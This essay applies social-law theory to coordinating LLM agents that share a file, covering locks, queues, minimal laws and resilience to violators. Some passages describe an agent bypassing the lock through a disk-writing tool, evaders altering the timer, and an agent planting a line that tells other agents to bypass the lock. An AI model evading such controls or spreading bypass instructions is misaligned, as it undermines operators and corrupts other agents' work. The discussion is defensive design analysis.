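If every agent obeys the law, only one can write at a time, and it starts from the current text. Without the law, two agents could read the same version, correct different prices and each write the file back, and the later write would erase the earlier correction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a lost update in *Position* and point out that language models make such errors more likely, because a model may think for minutes between reading and writing while other agents change the file.

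This law prevents clashes, but it isn't useful. A useful law must make it possible for each agent to get its edit into the file, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. This one allows the holder to wait forever, in which case the other four never write anything. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a similar problem at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its agents coordinated through a shared file with a lock, and some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

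A time limit prevents an agent from holding the lock forever. Two more constraints forbid an agent to write or wait once it has held the lock for ten steps. It can't take the lock again because it already holds it, so its only lawful action is to release it. A law made of bans can therefore require an action by forbidding all the alternatives, but it must leave at least one action lawful. In Galimullin and Kuijer's logic, a law that forbids an agent every action in some state doesn't apply to that agent there, so the agent may do anything. If the designer also banned releasing the lock with an edit unfinished, an agent still editing after ten steps would have no lawful action, and under this logic it could keep the lock.

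The limit isn't enough by itself, since four agents could pass the lock among themselves and leave out the fifth. The designer therefore has the interface put any agent that asks for a held lock in a queue and hand the lock to whichever agent has waited longest.

An agent that joins the queue has at most four others ahead of it, including the holder. Each can keep the lock for at most ten steps, and an agent that wants another turn has to rejoin at the back, so the longest possible wait is 4 × 10 = 40 steps. This happens if all five agents ask at the same moment and the interface puts this agent last. If its edit takes no more than ten steps, the agent finishes within 50 steps, whatever the others do with their turns, so the law is now useful for edits of that length. The number of states has grown from 6 to 3,251, counting every possible queue and every value of the timer, but the argument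 covers them all.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a large program together. Carlini found that the model can't tell time and will spend hours running tests. An agent like that can't follow a ten-step limit unaided, so the interface has to count the steps and take the lock back. If a step lasts 30 seconds, each agent gets five minutes with the lock and the last in the queue waits twenty.

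### An agent with another way in

Now suppose the operator gives one agent a command-line tool for producing sales reports, and the tool can also write to the disk where the price list is stored. The agent finds the lock taken and writes a new price directly into the file. The agent holding the lock, which received the file's text two minutes earlier, then writes its own version and erases the new price.

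The 40-step proof is correct for agents with four operations, but one of the agents now has a fifth. An agent can act outside the proof's assumptions without a bad motive. Lin's agents sometimes updated their coordination file without taking the lock, which Lin describes as brittleness rather than defiance. The remedy is to let only the interface write to the file, which is complete mediation for this one resource.

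A designer who counted only clashes would have stopped at the first two constraints, which already bring the number of clashes to zero. A ban on all writing would do the same. The classical test of success also counts the freedom that a law takes away. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) scores a law as the value of the properties it secures minus a penalty for its restrictions. Its example compares sixteen options for a small system that sends and receives messages. The law that secures all seven desirable properties scores 216 − 114 = 102, below the 110 for having no law. The two best laws score 137. These values are made up for illustration, and a real designer would have to estimate them, but the restrictions on the price list mainly cause waiting, which is easy to measure.

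To apply the test, the designer must also write down what the agents are trying to do. If one agent needs twelve steps to recalculate every price after a currency change, the law always prevents it from finishing, even though it gets the lock as promptly as the others. The wording of the goal matters too, because the 1995 definition requires only that an agent can reach a state in which its edit is in the file, and the next holder of the lock may lawfully delete that edit one step later. If edits must last, the designer needs another constraint, such as letting each agent change only the prices of its own products.

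Even a complete list of goals doesn't ensure that agents pursue the important ones. After Lin replaced the locks with a different check, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin got better results by having some agents plan the work and others carry it out.

Finally, each assumption behind the classical guarantee becomes something an operator can check before switching the agents on.

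| Assumption | Check for the price list |
|---|---|
| The designer knows the states | Does anything else replace the file, such as a nightly restore from backup? |
| The designer knows the actions | Which tools and accounts can write to the disk? |
| Agents can tell when a rule applies | Does the interface keep the timer and the queue? |
| The designer knows the goals | Does any edit take more than ten steps? |
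| Agents obey | What can an agent still do after the interface refuses a request? |
| The population stays as expected | How many agents may join? A sixth raises the longest wait to 50 steps. |

The check on tools and accounts would have caught the command-line tool, if the operator had repeated it before adding the tool.

### How little to forbid

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Their example is a group of robots that move around a ring of stations and can each see two stations in either direction. A law that makes every robot always move clockwise is useful but leaves the robots no choice. The minimal law forbids only two things: staying put if the station directly behind the robot is occupied, and moving backwards unless the two stations behind it are both free. On a ring of 20 stations, a robot that wants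 to reach the station directly behind it needs 19 steps under the first law, but often only one under the minimal law. The extra freedom depends on the robots' sensors, which the always-clockwise law doesn't require.

The price-list law is not minimal, because it makes an agent release the lock after ten steps even if nobody else wants it. The designer could apply the limit only when another agent is waiting. The longest wait would still be 40 steps, since an agent that has already had its ten steps must release the lock as soon as someone joins the queue. The twelve-step currency update could then succeed at quiet times, although the law doesn't guarantee this. This improvement was easy to find, but Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a designer can safely lift even one ban is NP-hard in general.

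A designer can also judge a law by how much it changes the existing system. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge prefer the law that achieves its aim with the least change, because people are more likely to accept it. They measure change either by counting forbidden transitions or by listing valued features of the old system and checking which ones the law destroys. They illustrate this with a laptop that an administrator lends to a director and some teachers, comparing four laws that settle where it goes after the director has had it. One law preserves every listed feature, but another loses the most important one, the guarantee that the laptop eventually returns to the administrator.

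Acceptance is relevant to software too, because a language model has habits from its training and will probably make fewer mistakes under rules that resemble ordinary practice. Carlini's agents shared their work through git, a standard tool for managing versions of code. Their edits often conflicted, but they generally resolved the conflicts themselves.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect smaller laws to cope better with changes in agents' goals and capabilities. They are surely right about goals, but for capabilities it depends on the change. If the operator switches to a slower model, a smaller law gives it more room to finish. But if the interface gains an operation that restores an earlier version of the file, a minimal law does not ban it, because no ban was necessary when the designer wrote the law. Under the classical convention, any agent could then wipe out the others' edits without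 taking the lock.

Default refusal gives the opposite result. A designer can combine the two approaches by forbidding as few of the well-understood operations as possible and refusing everything else until someone has reviewed it. When nobody knows what the agents can do, the delay for review seems worth accepting.

Another weakness of minimal laws is that they contain no redundant bans. Suppose the designer adds the constraint (write, the file has changed since I took the lock). If every agent obeys the lock, no one else changes the file while an agent holds it, so the ban never applies and a minimal law would omit it. But if another agent writes directly to the disk, the added ban stops the lock holder from erasing the new price. Lin tried a similar check in place of locks and found it simpler and more robust. The added ban doesn't protect the holder's own work, because a direct write never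 passes through the interface.

### When some agents do not comply

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) point out in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* that a minimal law achieves its purpose only if every agent it restricts complies. They also study how many agents can violate other laws before those laws fail.

Their example is a conference office with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents take turns to act:

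- Agent a needs the printer and a PC.
- Agent b needs the printer and a scanner.
- Agent c needs a scanner and a PC.
- Agent d needs only a scanner.

Under the law, once an agent has everything it needs, it must give it all back on its next turn. The aim is for every agent to keep getting what it needs. If a breaks the law, it can keep the printer forever and b never prints. Likewise, if b breaks it, b can keep the printer and a never prints. If only one of c and d breaks the law, b can use the other scanner, but if both keep their scanners, b never gets one.

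Ågotnes and colleagues define a law's resilience as the largest number of violators it can tolerate, whichever agents they are. Here the resilience is zero, because a or b can defeat the law alone. If a leaves the office, it is enough for any two of the remaining three agents to comply, so the resilience rises to one. If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, the resilience is two. Resilience depends on what the agents need as well as on the law, which is another reason to write down their goals. Computing resilience is hard in general, but a designer with four agents has only 16 groups of violators to check.

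A resilience of one sounds reassuring if violations are rare and independent. Suppose that, in the office after agent a has left, each of the three remaining agents has a 1% chance of keeping its equipment. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. But if c and d are copies of one model and misread the same sentence in their instructions in the same way, they fail together 1% of the time, which makes the law more than thirty times as likely to fail. Its resilience is still one under the definition, because c and d count as separate violators.

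Copies of a model tend to make the same move. Carlini's 16 agents took tasks by creating lock files, which worked while there were many separate tasks. When they had to get their program to handle the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by giving the agents different parts of the kernel to work on.

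Agents can also fail together without breaking any rule. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, even though no one has done anything forbidden. When five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acted simultaneously, they got stuck in 90% of 30 episodes, compared with 13% for agents that chose their moves at random. GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25%, which is hard to distinguish from random play at this sample size.

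Hasan and BusiReddyGari then added a rule to Gemini's prompt that even-numbered philosophers should reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. None of the next 20 episodes got stuck. This rule is a social law in the classical sense, and it worked even though the agents complied voluntarily. With only 20 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, and newer models may behave differently. A single round of messages before each move hardly helped (87% got stuck). Three rounds also brought the rate to zero, but the prompt rule did so without any messages.

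The theory can accommodate copies if the designer counts models instead of agents. Besides resilience, Ågotnes and colleagues let a designer specify exactly which combinations of agents must comply. In their example, a system stays cool as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. A designer could likewise require that a law still work if every agent running on any one model fails. The office law fails this test if c and d share a model, but passes if all three agents run on different ones. This requirement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because different models can still share a misunderstanding, especially of a badly worded rule.

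### Interference and evasion

Two agents that overwrite each other's prices are interfering with each other, whereas an agent that alters the lock's timer to get a longer turn is evading the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz developed their theory for interference, where agents get in each other's way while pursuing ordinary goals. The theory also covers obstruction by lawful means, because under the price-list law an agent that wants to hold up the others gets at most ten steps at a time, like any other agent.

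An evader looks for an action that the designer left out of the model, so a proof about the listed actions gives no protection against it. The number of past violations is also a poor guide to future ones, because an evader that is blocked can look for another way round. Ågotnes and colleagues note that agents may break a law by accident, for their own benefit, or irrationally, and resilience treats all these violations alike. That works for a forgetful agent, whose mistakes don't depend on where the law is weakest.

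One evader may also lead other agents to break the law. The price-list law restricts when an agent may write, but not what it may write. During its turn, an agent could lawfully add a line telling its colleagues to bypass the lock, and each colleague would read that line when it next received the text. A law designed to work despite one violator would then have several. The designer could prevent this by having the interface accept only product codes and prices, which would leave no free text for such an instruction.

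When an agent writes directly to the disk, an observer often can't tell whether it forgot the lock or deliberately bypassed it to avoid the queue. Slavkovik and colleagues propose monitoring behaviour separately from judging the kind of disobedience, and basing the response on that judgement. The system sanctions some violators but also records their disobedience as a sign that the norm may need reform. If several agents bypass the price-list lock at busy times, for instance, the ten-step turns may be too long. Trolls are also sanctioned, but their disobedience has no influence on reform. Judging the kind of disobedience correctly is difficult because an evader can present its violation as a mistake. For a valuable resource, it is safer to use a gate that blocks violations whatever the motive, and to make violations unprofitable where a gate can't block them.

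Interference between agents is common enough to deserve its own theory. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a team of agents completed 63.3% of its tasks when each agent had a separate working copy of the files, but only 55.5% without separate copies. A single agent completed 57.2%, so adding agents without isolating their work slightly lowered the completion rate. Yang and colleagues also attribute large shares of the failures in other tests to simultaneous access, but those shares are harder to assess because they include broad categories such as "inter-agent misalignment", which might have several causes.

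### Whether this is more than locking

A sceptic could reply that the price-list law is ordinary engineering, and that an experienced engineer could have designed all of it without reading Shoham and Tennenholtz. Locks, time limits, queues and restrictions on who may write to a disk are all standard. Database researchers have studied simultaneous edits for decades, and the dining philosophers problem dates from 1965, long before social laws.

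Much of this is right. The theory contributed no new mechanism to the example, and engineers already use the term starvation for an agent that waits forever. But a proof that every agent eventually gets the lock doesn't show that every agent can achieve its goal. The agent with the twelve-step update gets the lock every time and still fails. The definition of a useful law counts that as a failure because it is based on the agents' goals. The definition also applies to rules that don't involve locks, such as keeping to the right, and it lets designers compare working rules by how little they forbid or how many violators they can tolerate. These contributions are modest and may not justify much formal work for a single file. They matter more when several rules interact, because rules that are each sensible alone can together leave an agent with no way to reach its goal.

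Locking may also be the wrong mechanism for language models. *CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) argues that locks make other agents wait while one model thinks, and that the usual alternative, cancelling and retrying after a conflict, discards minutes of work. Its system instead notifies an agent when another has changed something it may depend on. The agent then judges whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected parts. On ten tasks with frequent conflicts, this was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work one after another, and correctness stayed within 5% of that baseline. Both locking and retrying lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel.

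A robot of the 1990s couldn't have made such repairs, so this is a real alternative to a law that forbids the conflict in advance. However, staying within 5% was a result measured on ten tasks and may not hold on others, while no agent that obeys the law can exceed 40 steps. A team of agents drafting a report would probably do better with CoAgent. For agents that move money between accounts, the queue is the better choice, because one wrong repair could do more harm than all the time saved is worth.
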